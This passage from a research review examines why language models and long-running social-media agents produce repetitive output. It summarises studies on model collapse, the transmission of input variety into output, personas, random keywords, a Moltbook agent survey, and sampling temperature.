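Ann and colleagues conclude that models lose their useful differences when they read each other's full solutions. The scores fit this explanation, but mixed teams working independently are also harder to beat because they can pick the best of three models' attempts. The direct evidence of convergence is weaker. The average distance between solutions was 0.315 when agents worked independently and 0.312 when they debated. It fell to 0.229 only when one model combined the separate proposals, which on most problems meant copying the best one.

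Communication worked well when it helped agents find an error that was easy to fix. In a problem about packing items under a weight limit, mixed teams that debated found a valid solution in all ten runs, compared with two of ten for teams that used one model. All the problems had a numerical score, so the results may not apply to essays or social media posts. Still, both studies suggest that an agent should form its own ideas before it reads other agents' work.

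### Why fresh data works differently in training

Concern about machine-written text began with its use in training. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues showed that models trained repeatedly on model-generated text lose variety and eventually produce text unlike the original data, an effect called model collapse. Druck and Smith illustrate it with a die. Ten rolls of a fair die have about a 16% chance of containing no 2. If someone reweights the die to match those rolls, it will never show a 2 again, and each further round of rolling and reweighting can eliminate another number.

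Fresh data can stop this process. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the research, Alemohammad and colleagues found that models decay without a constant supply of real data, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that keeping all the earlier data alongside the new prevents collapse. Dohmatob and colleagues found that even a small share of machine-generated data can be harmful, so researchers still disagree about how much real data a model needs.

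Human writing can protect a model from sameness during training, but it works differently for a running agent. In training, human text changes the model's weights and can keep rare answers likely enough to appear in response to many later prompts. A running agent's weights stay fixed, so a human essay affects its output only while the essay, or something the agent wrote about it, is in the context.

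Fixed weights also protect the agent from permanent damage. A model that has lost rare answers in training needs new training to recover them, whereas an agent whose feeds have filled with its own articles can recover once its owner removes those articles, provided its memory has not stored the same ideas. But the agent recovers only the variety its model already had. Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3 recovered a median of 40% of its lost diversity, but this recovery came from new weights, which an agent cannot acquire by reading.

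## How much of the variety in the input reaches the output?

An article in the city agent's context may change the whole argument of the next post or only its opening sentence. How much a broader diet helps therefore depends on how much of the sources' variety reaches the posts.

### Dividing output variety into two parts

Zhang, Xin and Zhong (2026), in *Where You Inject Diversity Matters*, measure this with entropy. They call the task X, the part of the input that varies from run to run Z, and the output Y. For the city agent, X might be the instruction to write today's post and Z the article it reads. The entropy of the output then has two parts:

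H(Y|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + H(Y|X,Z)

The vertical bar means "given". H(Y|X) is the total variety of the outputs for one task. I(Y;Z|X) is the realized diversity, the part that comes from changes in the source. H(Y|X,Z) is the residual diversity, the part that comes from random token sampling when the source stays the same.

The realized diversity also equals the variety of the sources minus whatever gets lost on the way:

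I(Y;Z|X) = H(Z|X) − H(Z|X,Y)

H(Z|X) is the injected diversity, or how much the sources themselves vary. H(Z|X,Y) is the information loss. It measures how unsure a reader who saw only the output would be about which source the model had read. The transmission score is the share of the injected diversity that reaches the output:

T = I(Y;Z|X) / H(Z|X)

Suppose the city agent receives one of four equally likely articles each morning, and each suggests a different idea for a post. The injected diversity is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The table gives the result for four ways the agent might behave.

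| What the agent writes | Total (bits) | Residual (bits) | Realized (bits) | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the article's idea | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Always the first idea | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any of the four ideas at random | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The article's idea half the time, otherwise the first idea | 1.55 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

In the last row, the first idea has a probability of 0.625 and each of the others 0.125, which gives a total entropy of 1.55 bits. The article that suggests the first idea always leads to that idea, leaving no residual variety. Each of the other three articles leads to one of two ideas with equal probability, which leaves 1 bit. The average over the four articles is 0.75 bits, and subtracting this from the total gives a realized diversity of 0.80 bits and a T of about 0.40. The agent that picks ideas at random has the most varied output possible, but none of that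 variety comes from its reading.

If the half-attentive agent chooses from sixteen articles with sixteen different ideas, its output entropy rises from 1.55 to 2.83 bits, but it still writes the first idea 53% of the time, down from 62.5%. More sources add variety only to the posts that draw on the reading. The other posts won't change unless the agent follows its sources more often, and how readily a model does so may depend on its post-training.

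A low transmission score can also mean that the sources repeat each other. If eight articles contain only four ideas, each covered by two articles, an agent that follows every article receives 3 bits of variety and realizes 2, so T is 0.67. If the sources are ten rewrites of one press release, even a perfectly attentive agent would score 0. Counting ideas instead of articles avoids this problem. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends on how a researcher represents the source and the output.

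*Conditional Vendi Score* (2024) makes the same split using embeddings. The Vendi Score is the exponential of an entropy, so its two parts multiply instead of adding. In the half-attentive case with four articles, the posts contain the equivalent of about 2.9 different ideas, the product of a factor of 1.7 from the reading and a factor of 1.7 from chance.

### Three levels of variation

Zhang and colleagues used this framework to compare ways of getting many different answers to one request. They sort methods into levels by what the varying source contains. Level 0 has no varying source, so the answers differ only by chance. At level 1, the source changes each time but contains no information about the answer, as with a random string. At level 2, the source is a specification of features such as the answer's perspective, tone and focus.

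The researchers built two level 2 methods. In Diverse Outline, the model writes all its outlines in one pass. Each outline is a list of four to six keywords, and no two lists may share more than one keyword. In Keyword, the model names four dimensions, such as tone, and eight possible values for each. This gives 4,096 (8⁴) combinations, and a program picks 20 that differ as much as possible. With both methods, the model then writes one answer for each outline or selected combination.

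The tests ran GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Mistral-Large-3 and the much smaller Qwen3-4B on short fiction, poems, debate arguments, everyday questions and the NoveltyBench prompts. Each task had 100 prompts, except the debates, which had 41. Each method produced 20 answers per prompt, and another model rated the difference between pairs of answers from 1 to 10. On everyday questions, Qwen3-4B's answers scored 2.1 with a plain request, 2.2 with random strings, 5.6 with Diverse Outline and 5.8 with Keyword. The judge also rated the answers from both level 2 methods as slightly better than the plain ones. Specifications had a similar advantage with the other models and tasks.

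The gain is smaller when measured by the number of distinct answers. On NoveltyBench, Diverse Outline raised the number of distinct answers out of 20 from 11.0 to 13.9 for Qwen3-4B, but only from 15.3 to 16.8 for GPT-5-mini and from 17.9 to 18.0 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The judge may have given credit for changes of tone and format, which the specifications produce by design. For example, when the researchers asked GPT-5-mini for the best first phone for a teenager, all 20 plain answers recommended the Google Pixel 7a. With the specifications, the model recommended several other phones, but one Keyword answer recommended the Pixel again in a skeptical tone.

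### How much of a specification gets through

The researchers estimated transmission scores only for Qwen3-4B.

| Task | Diverse Outline | Keyword | Random string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate arguments | 0.565 | 0.457 | 0.002 |
| Everyday questions | 0.552 | 0.464 | 0.003 |
| NoveltyBench | 0.507 | 0.476 | 0.006 |
| Short fiction | 0.463 | 0.388 | 0.003 |
| Poems | 0.243 | 0.165 | 0.000 |

The poems had the highest output entropy of any task but the lowest transmission scores. Most of their variety was residual, because the wording of a poem can change a lot even when the outline stays the same.

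Qwen3-4B's repeated answers from any single outline had lower entropy than its answers to a plain request. When the outline changed each time, total entropy was higher than with a plain request. Spreading 20 answers over ten outlines instead of two also increased the embedding distance between answers from different outlines, but answers from the same outline remained about as similar as before.

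The researchers also made the Keyword specifications less varied by forcing them to share values on one or more dimensions, and the diversity of the answers fell roughly in proportion. Because the rest of the method stayed the same, this is the study's best evidence that varied specifications caused the varied answers.

The scores are less reliable as literal shares of the outline's information that reaches the answer. Zhang and colleagues divide bits per token of the answer by bits per token of the outline, although the answers are much longer. On everyday questions, the realized diversity with Diverse Outline was 1.74 bits per token, which would be more than 300 bits for a 200-word answer. At the rate implied by the study, a 30-token outline contains less than 100 bits, and an answer can't carry more information about an outline than the outline contains. Part of the problem is that the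 researchers estimated output entropy from only ten outlines per prompt, which they show tends to overestimate it. The large gap between specifications and random strings is more trustworthy than the claim that about half of a specification reaches the answer.

The model also wrote the specifications, so they contained no outside information. The experiment shows that Qwen3-4B could plan more varied answers than it gave to a plain request, but not that variety in news articles would reach the output equally well. The prompts told the model to follow each specification, whereas the city agent could read an article about grafting fruit trees and still draw its usual lesson about maintenance.

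### Random words and dictionary keywords

In *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts*, Agrawal and Goyal (2026) tested input unrelated to the task. They wrote 100 requests such as "Name 10 Hollywood actors" and put a random word or sentence in front of each. Four models answered every request 100 times with and without the addition.

If a model named the same ten items every time, the entropy would be 3.32 bits. Random words raised the average from 3.85 to 4.16 bits for Gemma 3 4B, a small model, and from 3.65 to 3.69 bits for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The effective number of items therefore rose from about 14 to 18 for Gemma and from 12.6 to 12.9 for Claude. The gains were statistically significant for every model, but Claude's was too small for a user to notice.

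Adding more random words did not help. In a version of the test that asked for the best-known or largest items, the entropy of Gemma's output was 4.09 bits with one random word and 4.08 with ten. Strings of random letters reportedly worked as well as words, but the figures for the two conditions match to the last digit in every case, which suggests a copying error.

Random words had a larger effect when the model had to work out how they related to the task. *MetaMuse* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2025) asked models to invent algorithms for deciding which data to remove from a full cache and for packing items into as few bins as possible. Plain requests kept producing variations on well-known methods, even when the prompt included all the earlier solutions. MetaMuse instead gives the model four keywords for each solution, drawn at random from 2,899 common English words.

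The model then lists properties of each keyword, relates them to the problem, combines the results into a design and writes the code. In one example, it goes from "flower" to a ring of petals, and from there to a circular buffer, which stores data in a loop.

Ma and colleagues avoided the difficulty of judging meaning by running the algorithms. They scored each one on 30 test workloads and counted algorithms with identical lists of scores as one. Out of 350 solutions per method, MetaMuse produced on average 1.3 to 1.8 times as many distinct ones as other language-model methods. Its best solutions also performed better than nearly all the alternatives, so the extra variety did not come from broken programs.

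The steps mattered as well as the keywords. With GPT-4o and random keywords, the number of distinct cache algorithms rose from 149 without the steps to 175 with them. It reached 197 when a program also chose the keywords based on the results of earlier solutions. Without the steps, the model sometimes used a keyword only as a variable name, which didn't change the algorithm.

The city agent could use its reading in the same superficial way, mentioning fruit trees in the first sentence and then returning to the unseen work of maintenance. Telling it to list what is particular about grafting before it chooses an argument might prevent this, but none of these studies tested such an instruction on news or opinion writing.

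### Personas, constraints and human problems

Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, compared several kinds of input on the same task, asking GPT-4o for new products for college students priced under $50. For the plain request, personas, constraints and sonnets, they generated 2,000 ideas in sessions of 100 and analyzed a random sample of 100. They measured diversity as the mean pairwise embedding distance. The last column shows how much of the gap between the plain request and human ideas each method closed.

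| Input or method | Diversity | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Human ideas | 0.773 | 100% |
| Random student personas | 0.757 | 83% |
| Problems identified by people | 0.739 | 64% |
| Random design constraints | 0.735 | 60% |
| Instructions to revise ideas step by step | 0.698 | 20% |
| Random Shakespeare sonnets | 0.686 | 7% |
| Plain request | 0.679 | 0% |
| One idea per independent session | 0.452 | none |

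The sonnets made almost no difference, although they were rich human writing from outside the model. Kong and colleagues also had no reliable success with giving unrelated text to conversing agents. A constraint of a few words, such as requiring the product to fold flat to fit in an envelope, made a much larger difference. It applied directly to the task and ruled out many of the usual answers. Relevance therefore seems to matter more than the amount or literary quality of the text.

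The human problems came from 100 student ideas. GPT-4o received an idea and proposed ten other solutions to the same problem, and a program picked one at random. This condition is the closest to a broader information diet, because the variety came from what different people had noticed in their lives. But personas did at least as well without any human observations, so the result doesn't show that outside information is necessary.

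Independent sessions did much worse than a plain request, probably because the model had no access to its earlier ideas and so could not avoid repeating them. Models on NoveltyBench also lacked this access when they generated each answer independently.

Terwiesch and colleagues also tested whether stranger inputs produce more variety. They used five sets of personas, ranging from nearly identical business students to Mars colonists and a sentient cloud. The nearly identical students produced the least diverse ideas, but the strangest personas produced less diverse ideas than ordinary students with different backgrounds. Extreme but physically possible constraints, such as requiring the product to fit inside a walnut shell, worked best. Impossible ones, such as requiring it to run on happiness, did worse. A very strange input can make all the ideas unusual while leaving them just as similar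 to one another.

Differences among the inputs seem to matter more than how strange each input is. Moon (2026), in *Breaking Homogeneity*, used a program to evolve sets of personas that differed from each other as much as possible. On a standard creativity test that asks for unusual uses of an object, responses were 78.8% more diverse with these personas than with the task alone. On a second set of open-ended requests, the evolved personas separated the responses nearly twice as much as random personas did.

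A model can keep its writing habits even when it is given different personas. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) examined introductions that models wrote in the voices of many different characters. Qwen3-4B's characters differed consistently from each other, but 13.6% of their introductions began with the same sentence pattern once names and numbers were removed. An embedding score could reflect the new occupations and backgrounds without detecting the shared sentence pattern. Terwiesch and colleagues rewrote human and GPT-4 ideas in one style and found that most of the gap between them remained, but they did not report the same check for ideas produced with personas.

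### The dispute over random strings

The near-zero scores for random strings conflict with an earlier study's results for the same method. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) propose that a model write a random string, manipulate it and use the result to choose an answer. To simulate a coin flip, for example, the model might add up the characters' codes and answer "heads" if the total is even.

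Misaki and Akiba tested the method on NoveltyBench with DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. The average number of distinct answers out of eight rose from 4.70 to 6.19 on the benchmark's curated prompts and from 3.39 to 5.25 on requests from real users. On the same benchmark, however, Zhang and colleagues found that the number of distinct answers out of 20 fell from 15.3 to 4.7 for GPT-5-mini, from 17.9 to 11.2 for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 14.5 to 9.8 for Mistral-Large-3 and from 11.0 to 6.0 for Qwen3-4B.

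A model's ability explains part of the conflict. Small models often fail at the arithmetic or choose a poor procedure. Misaki and Akiba found that the method made Qwen3-4B worse at choosing evenly between two or three options, although it helped with uneven probabilities. But ability can't explain the losses for the larger models, since the method had helped an earlier version of DeepSeek-V3 choose among listed options.

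The models may also have used the string differently. Misaki and Akiba stress that the model must write out how it manipulates the string, because otherwise it may invent a derivation and ignore the string. In their summary of the method, Zhang and colleagues say that the model conditions its answer on the string, but they don't mention the manipulation. If their models skipped that step, the string would have had little effect.

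The two studies also started from different temperatures. DeepSeek-R1 ran at 0.6, which limits variety. Raising the temperature to 1.0 without a string increased its distinct answers from 4.70 to 5.57, more than half of the gain from the string method. The models in the newer study already ran at 1.0 by default. The higher starting temperature could explain a smaller gain but not a loss. Running both teams' prompts on the same model would help show why the results differ.

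The transmission score (T) alone is a poor test of a random string. A string of 24 printable characters can contain about 158 bits, while a choice among eight equally likely answers needs only 3, so T would be about 0.02 even if the string completely determined the answer. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the better evidence that the strings failed is that the realized diversity was 0.00 bits per token and the number of distinct answers fell. Poems were a partial exception, since the judge rated them as more varied with random strings for all four models, but they became less varied for three models when measured by embedding distance.

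DeepSeek-R1 gave 6.00 distinct answers when a program supplied the string, nearly as many as when the model generated its own. According to an analysis of its reasoning, the model usually listed possible answers and used the string to pick one. For creative requests, it more often built a template and used parts of the string to fill in the details. In both cases, the string selected from options the model had thought of itself. A meaningless input can therefore increase variety without adding information if the model has a procedure for applying it to the task.

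### Different documents and the distance between them

News articles and research papers do add information. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) tested how research papers affected the research ideas that four models generated across 15 topics. The models worked either without literature or with a set of papers chosen by one of five retrieval strategies.

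Ideas that came from the same set of papers were more alike than ideas produced without literature, whichever strategy had chosen the papers. But when the researchers pooled ideas from different sets, four of the five strategies increased overall diversity by 10.2% to 18.1%, while the fifth reduced it by 0.8%. The fifth strategy also chose the most similar sets of papers, with an average distance of 0.046 between sets, compared with 0.066 to 0.115 for the others. After the researchers accounted for topic and strategy, the distance between paper sets still had a correlation of 0.50 with the diversity of the ideas.

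As with outlines, each source narrowed the output and changing the source widened it, but the gain from papers was smaller. On everyday questions, Diverse Outline increased Qwen3-4B's embedding distance by 84%, from 0.19 to 0.35. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tasks and models, but papers, unlike outlines, don't tell a model how to write its answer. Some of the gain from papers may also come from new subject matter alone. The novelty scores of individual ideas varied little between strategies.

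The studies suggest that an input is more likely to reach the output if it is relevant to the task (or the model has to work out a connection), specific enough to exclude the model's usual answer, and different from the other inputs in ways that matter for the task. Fifty feeds that report the same city news would meet only the first condition. The city agent would have a better chance of making two different arguments if it read an engineer's account of why one tram line fails in cold weather and, the next day, a shopkeeper's objection to the plan to replace the line.

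## What happened when running agents were given outside material?

A document can change one answer without changing an agent's habits. The city agent might write an unusual post on the day it reads about grafting fruit trees, then return to writing about maintenance the next morning, when its memory again supplies mostly old posts. Few studies follow agents long enough to show whether a change lasts. The largest one covers Moltbook, where owners decide what to give their agents and the agents post for weeks.

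### Narrowing on Moltbook

Lai and colleagues collected 13.5 million posts and comments that 181,585 agents published between January and June 2026. Most of those agents soon stopped publishing, so the researchers focused on 30,076 that had published at least ten items at regular intervals. Even in this group, only 7,646 agents were active in more than one calendar week.

The researchers had enough data to follow 1,793 agents through their first four weeks. Within-agent diversity fell by an average of 0.013 per week, on a scale where two unrelated Reddit posts have a distance of about 0.89. Older agents were also less varied than younger ones in the same calendar week, so a platform-wide change is an unlikely explanation for the decline.

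Of 2,612 agents with at least four weeks of data, 65% became less varied, though the decline was statistically significant for only 13%. Another 7% became significantly more varied. Only 45% moved closer to their peers.

The researchers applied the same formula to Reddit users. Among accounts with at least eight weeks of activity, a week of writing had an average diversity of 0.79 for Reddit users and 0.49 for agents. These agents lost about 0.005 per week, or roughly 0.04 over eight weeks, which is much smaller than the 0.30 gap, so they must have been much less varied than people from early on. Self-conditioning could still have contributed to this early difference, because many agents publish dozens of items in their first week.

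Some of the gap probably comes from the range of topics people discuss on Reddit. The human sample covered 34,178 forums, and the researchers did not match it to the agents by topic. Someone who comments on football, plumbing and a television series gets a high score even if none of their opinions are original.

Lai and colleagues found that 3,818 agents, or 12.7%, ranked in the top fifth for both within-agent diversity and between-agent distinctiveness. But only 365 of these had at least four weeks of data, and 294 of those showed no significant decline in rank on either measure. A high-ranking agent could still lack variety by human standards. In the groups compared with Reddit users, the most diverse tenth of the agents' weeks was about as diverse as the least diverse tenth of the human weeks.

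### What the owners of varied agents did

Lai and colleagues used their interviews and survey of owners to learn what set these agents apart. In the survey, they divided the agents at the platform's median for within-agent diversity. Among the fifty owners who had changed their agent's setup, those with agents above the median differed from those with agents below it in what they had changed most recently.

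| Most recent change | Owners of more varied agents | Owners of less varied agents |
|---|---|---|
| Model settings, tools or information sources | 39.4% | 5.9% |
| Stored context, memory or reflection | 18.2% | 47.1% |

The two groups of owners intervened about equally often. Among those with more varied agents, 68.6% typically made changes at least once a week, compared with 61.1% of the others.

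In interviews, one owner said he had talked with his agent at length about personal, cultural and intellectual subjects, including books that had influenced him. "I gave my agent a library card," he said. Another owner's agent wrote about investing but drew on current events, history and philosophy. Both agents ranked at the 98.8th percentile for within-agent diversity, so a well-defined task does not have to make an agent repetitive. But they ranked only at the 54.8th and 58.9th percentiles for between-agent distinctiveness.

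Three other owners, whose agents ranked high on both measures, had supplied more idiosyncratic material. One used theology, an invented religion and the biology of slugs, and advised others to "feed it something that is not about AI". Another started from food affordability, which he knew about from volunteering, and the third drew on long-standing interests in information theory and science fiction.

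This pattern has a plausible explanation. Broad material gives an agent several subjects to move between, but other owners may have supplied the same famous books and news. Personal material makes an agent distinctive because few other agents have it. But the pattern comes from only five owners, and the survey did not cover how unusual anyone's material was.

The investment agent also shows how an agent's reading might influence its posts. According to the agent, every post has to begin with a current event, add a non-obvious historical precedent, apply a named thinker's idea and end with a question. Such a format makes the agent use its material, much as MetaMuse's written steps made a model work with its random keywords. But agents can describe themselves incorrectly. Another owner's agent described an approval step before each post, and the owner told the researchers that no such step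 existed.

### Did the material cause the variety?

The survey percentages come from very few people. The 39.4% is 13 of 33 owners, and the 5.9% is one of 17. If three more of those 17 had given the same answer, their share would have been 23.5%. The differences in the table have p-values of 0.018 and 0.047. Owners chose among six kinds of change, and neither difference would meet a strict correction for six comparisons, which requires a p-value below about 0.008. Lai and colleagues describe these results as exploratory.

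The first answer also combines information sources with model settings and tools. Some of the 13 owners may have added new feeds, while others may have raised the temperature or switched search tools, so the survey doesn't show how many broadened their agent's information diet.

The repetition could also have led to the memory change, since an owner who notices an agent repeating itself may suspect its memory and change it. The researchers calculated an agent's diversity over all the weeks they had observed, but asked owners about the last 30 days of its activity, so much of the output could have come before the change.

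A subtler problem is that the survey covered only agents in the upper half of the platform for distinctiveness. The less varied agents in it were therefore unusual in keeping to a narrow range while still differing from their peers, and their owners may have wanted that. For the interviews, Lai and colleagues chose people by their agents' scores and included owners of more typical agents for comparison. But eleven interviews can't show how often owners supply rich material and still get a repetitive agent.

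Several other differences between agents could also explain these associations. A narrow assignment lowers within-agent diversity whatever the agent reads. The agents ran on different models, and some owners switched models during the study. Moltbook does not record whether owners wrote or edited posts. Owners of more varied agents were also more likely to judge their agents by originality (68.6% versus 38.9%), so they may have rewritten instructions or looked for a more inventive model as well as supplying more material.

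Agents on Moltbook also get material from each other. Among long-running agents with identifiable owners, comments made up an average of 48% of output, and median diversity in the first week was 0.52. Among all regularly active agents, the figures were 7% and 0.17. Agents that comment on other agents' posts take up their subjects, which could explain some of the difference in diversity, although the first group was also much more active.

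Lai and colleagues looked for a wider effect of this kind in Moltbook's communities. When the share of highly ranked agents in a community rose by one percentage point, the posts of its other agents were 0.34% more diverse. The estimate was positive in all six versions of the analysis, but its confidence interval excluded zero in only two. The highly ranked agents may have influenced the others, or all of them may have been responding to a busy news week.

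### Unrelated text in a closed conversation

An experiment can avoid these problems because the researchers decide which agents receive new material. Kong and colleagues ran one with three copies of GPT-4-mini in the same closed loop as their other conversations. Every 30 rounds, the software added passages of unrelated text to the agents' prompts, without storing the passages in the agents' memory. Each of the three conversations lasted 200 rounds, so the agents received new text about six times.

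The conversations shifted when a passage arrived and then returned to their previous range. Outside these moments, their average distance from the opening was 0.203, close to the average of 0.192 in the second half of the longer, undisturbed conversations, although those involved five different models. Kong and colleagues compare the result to Alan Turing's remark that a person can inject an idea into a machine, which responds and then falls quiet like a piano string struck by a hammer.

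The experiment was a very limited test of an information diet. The three agents each spoke once a round, so they produced at least 90 messages between interruptions. They had no task that a passage could help with, and once the passage was gone, only their replies to it could remain in memory. The result suggests that occasional, irrelevant text does not redirect a conversation for long, but it is weak evidence about the effect of relevant articles that arrive every day and stay in memory. Kong and colleagues call for research on human input and external data.

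### People as a continuing source

Human participants can supply new material much more often. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) had writers pass stories around a five-by-five grid for 25 rounds. They ran one such network with only people, one with only GPT-4o and one with both, all starting from the same short story. In each round, the writer at each position chose a story from a neighboring position and elaborated on it. No person wrote more than once, so the mixed network received fresh human contributions throughout.

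GPT-4o's stories were the most varied at first, but their diversity score fell by 0.034 between the first five rounds and the last five. The score for the mixed network of people and agents rose by 0.098 and ended the highest of the three. This is the most encouraging experimental result for adding people to a group of agents.

But the researchers calculated diversity from weighted word counts, so the score mainly reflects wording. People tended to keep elements of the original story, such as John and the key, while GPT-4o drifted toward dreams and the cosmos. A network that contains both kinds of story has a larger vocabulary even if neither the people nor GPT-4o become more inventive. Readers also rated the mixed network's stories as less creative, at an average of 2.33 out of 5, compared with 2.48 for people alone and 3.57 for GPT-4o alone. Each condition seems to have run only once, since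 the 625 contributions reported for the human network and for the GPT-4o network are exactly what 25 positions produce in 25 rounds. A second run could have ended differently.

Studies of co-writing look more closely at what a model does with a person's ideas. *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (Fundal and Bizzoni, 2026) analyzed 87 stories that a person and a model wrote in alternating turns of 25 to 30 words. Fundal and Bizzoni used another language model to calculate each turn's surprisal, which is the average of −log₂ p over its tokens, where p is each token's probability. The lower the surprisal, the easier the turn is to predict. Given the story so far, the models' turns were easier to predict than the people's, so people introduced more new material.

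This study had no stories by two people or two models for comparison. Fundal, Bizzoni and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Introduce, Models Elaborate*, added both. They also measured how much each turn influenced the next one:

uptake = (S without the turn − S with the turn) / S without the turn

S is the surprisal of the next turn given the story so far, calculated either without or with the turn being measured. If a person introduces a dragon and the model continues with the dragon, the person's turn makes the model's turn easier to predict, so uptake is high.

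| Turn written by | Next turn written by | Uptake |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Model | 30.0% |
| Person | Person | 17.2% |
| Model | Person | 12.0% |
| Model | Model | 38.4% |

Models built on a person's contribution more than other people did, which is good news for an owner who wants to steer an agent. But they built on another model's contribution even more. Models may simply stick closely to whatever they have just read, and machine-written text may be especially easy for them to continue. If so, an agent that mostly reads other agents' writing could take in a lot of material without moving far from its usual ideas.

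High uptake also doesn't mean the stories are varied. The measure covers only the next turn of one story, and a model could accept every idea people offer, such as a dragon, a ship or a missing key, and still develop them all in the same way. The stories lasted about ten exchanges, which is too short to measure drift over weeks.

### Research papers as a source

Systems that generate research ideas often retrieve papers first. In an early and influential test, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 language-technology researchers to write and review ideas. Without knowing the source of each idea, reviewers rated those from a retrieval-based agent as more novel than those from experts. However, this comparison between the agent and people does not isolate the effect of the retrieved papers, partly because the agent also generated more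 ideas than it needed and ranked them.

*Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* isolated the effect of the papers. Giving an LLM the same set of papers each time made its ideas 5.6% to 17.9% less varied than giving it none, depending on how the researchers chose the set. Changing the papers made every part of the ideas more varied, including the problem they addressed and the plan for testing them.

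With four models from 2025, retrieval raised overall diversity by an average of 0.015 compared with no literature, but with their 2026 successors it lowered diversity by 0.015. Most of this change came from the newer models' output without papers, which was more diverse by 0.027. The change was largest for GLM and Qwen and very small for Nemotron. Over the same period, the effect of papers on quality improved from a loss of 0.169 points on a ten-point scale to a gain of 0.081. Results from older models may therefore overstate how much variety a current agent would gain from reading.

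The researchers also traced which papers a model had used by removing one of the eight papers at a time and measuring how much the model's predictions for the same idea changed. In 79.3% of cases, only one or two papers had the largest influence on the four main parts of an idea. The first paper in the list had between 21.7% and 34.5% of the total influence, even after the researchers shuffled the order. An equal share would have been 12.5%.

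For the city agent, fifty articles in one context might therefore have little more effect than two or three. The owner could give it a few different articles each day, or at least change which one comes first. This would fit the study's other finding that groups of ideas were more diverse when their main sources varied more (a correlation of 0.70), but the researchers have not tested whether deliberately changing the main source increases diversity.

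These experiments are better controlled than the Moltbook study, but they don't involve a running agent. The models generated each idea in a separate session with no memory of the others, so their earlier ideas could not lead them to repeat themselves.

### Why the results differ

The studies differ in almost every feature that could matter.

| New material | How often it arrived | How long it stayed | Who chose it |
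|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated passages | Every 30 rounds | Not stored | Researchers |
| People in story networks | Every round | As long as others passed it on | Participants |
| A human co-writer's turns | Every second turn | The whole story | The co-writer |
| Research papers | With every request | One request | A retrieval program |
| Moltbook owners' material | Varied by owner | Varied by owner | Mostly the owner |

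Relevance is one likely explanation. A co-writer's turn is part of the story the model has to continue, so the model can't easily ignore it, whereas an unrelated passage in an aimless conversation gives it nothing to continue. The Shakespeare sonnets that barely changed GPT-4o's product ideas were also irrelevant to the task. Transmission from input to output would probably be much lower for such text than for a co-writer's turn, however it is measured.

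How often outside material arrives matters for a similar reason. A human co-writer supplied about half the words in a story, while Kong and colleagues' agents wrote at least 90 messages for each interruption. Giving a busy agent one interesting book may be closer to the second case.

Storing the material could prolong its influence, but only if the memory system retrieves it. If the city agent saves its article on grafting, a search based on similarity probably won't retrieve it until another item about plants appears. The agent could also store its own summary of the article, which might already contain the usual lesson. Nobody has compared these possibilities in an agent that runs for weeks.

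A person who chooses the material can respond to what the agent is doing. When the owner of the food affordability agent saw it repeating itself, he widened its scope. A program that adds text every 30 rounds can't adjust in this way. Owners also know things that few other agents have read about, such as what they learned as volunteers. But an owner who picks material only from a favorite subject may narrow the agent further.

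The studies also measured different outcomes, from word variety to the uptake of a single turn, so their numbers would not be directly comparable even if the frequency, relevance and storage of the outside material had been the same.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies randomly assigned long-running agents to narrow or broad information diets. To do so, researchers could start many copies of one agent with the same model, instructions and memory. Half would read five closely related feeds and half fifty unrelated ones. Both groups would read the same number of words per day, so their reading would differ only in breadth. Within each half, some agents would store what they read and others would not.

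The agents would then run for at least six weeks and write about the same test articles at the beginning and the end. Another group could have an owner who changes the feeds whenever the posts become repetitive. If this group did better than agents whose feeds changed on a fixed schedule, the owner's judgment would account for some of the improvement.

The experiment would need far more than three runs per group. The Moltbook comparison with Reddit implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.14 for weekly diversity. A common rule of thumb for an 80% chance of detecting a difference d is:

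agents per group = 16 × (standard deviation / d)²

For a difference of 0.05, one-sixth of the gap between agents and Reddit users, this gives about 125 agents per group. Identical copies would probably vary less than Moltbook's mixed population, so fewer might be enough. Researchers would still need to repeat the experiment with several models, because the effect of research papers reversed between one model generation and the next.

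## How do new inputs compare with other remedies?

Besides changing the feeds, the owner of the city agent can change how the model samples, what the prompt asks for, or how the agent uses its earlier posts. All of these can work with a model accessed through a company's interface. Retraining changes the model itself, but requires access to the weights or a provider that offers fine-tuning.

### Raising the temperature

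Raising the temperature is the easiest remedy to apply, since it changes only one setting and adds no tokens. A temperature of T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T before rescaling. A temperature above 1 makes rare tokens more likely at every step, which changes the wording of a post more readily than its argument.

In *Where You Inject Diversity Matters*, Zhang and colleagues compared short fiction written by DeepSeek-V3.2 at temperatures of 1.0 and 1.5. The stories shared far fewer phrases at 1.5 (Self-BLEU fell from 0.17 to 0.07), but a model judge rated them less different from each other (4.74 out of 10, down from 5.31) and slightly worse (7.91, down from 8.21). On NoveltyBench, however, the higher temperature raised the number of distinct answers out of 20 from 17.9 to 19.3.

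A high temperature also makes nonsense more likely. Suppose that at some point in a sentence, one fitting word has a probability of 99.9%, and 1,000 unsuitable tokens split the remaining 0.1% evenly. At a temperature of 1.5, the unsuitable tokens' combined share rises to about 9%, and a post has hundreds of such points. Slocum and colleagues include a two-sentence story about a doctor, generated at a temperature of 1.4, that breaks down into fragments of computer code.

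A program can discard the least likely tokens before sampling, but this also removes variety. With such a cutoff, Qwen3-4B gave 7.4 distinct answers on NoveltyBench at a temperature of 1.5, compared with 11.0 at its default settings.

### Asking for several answers at once

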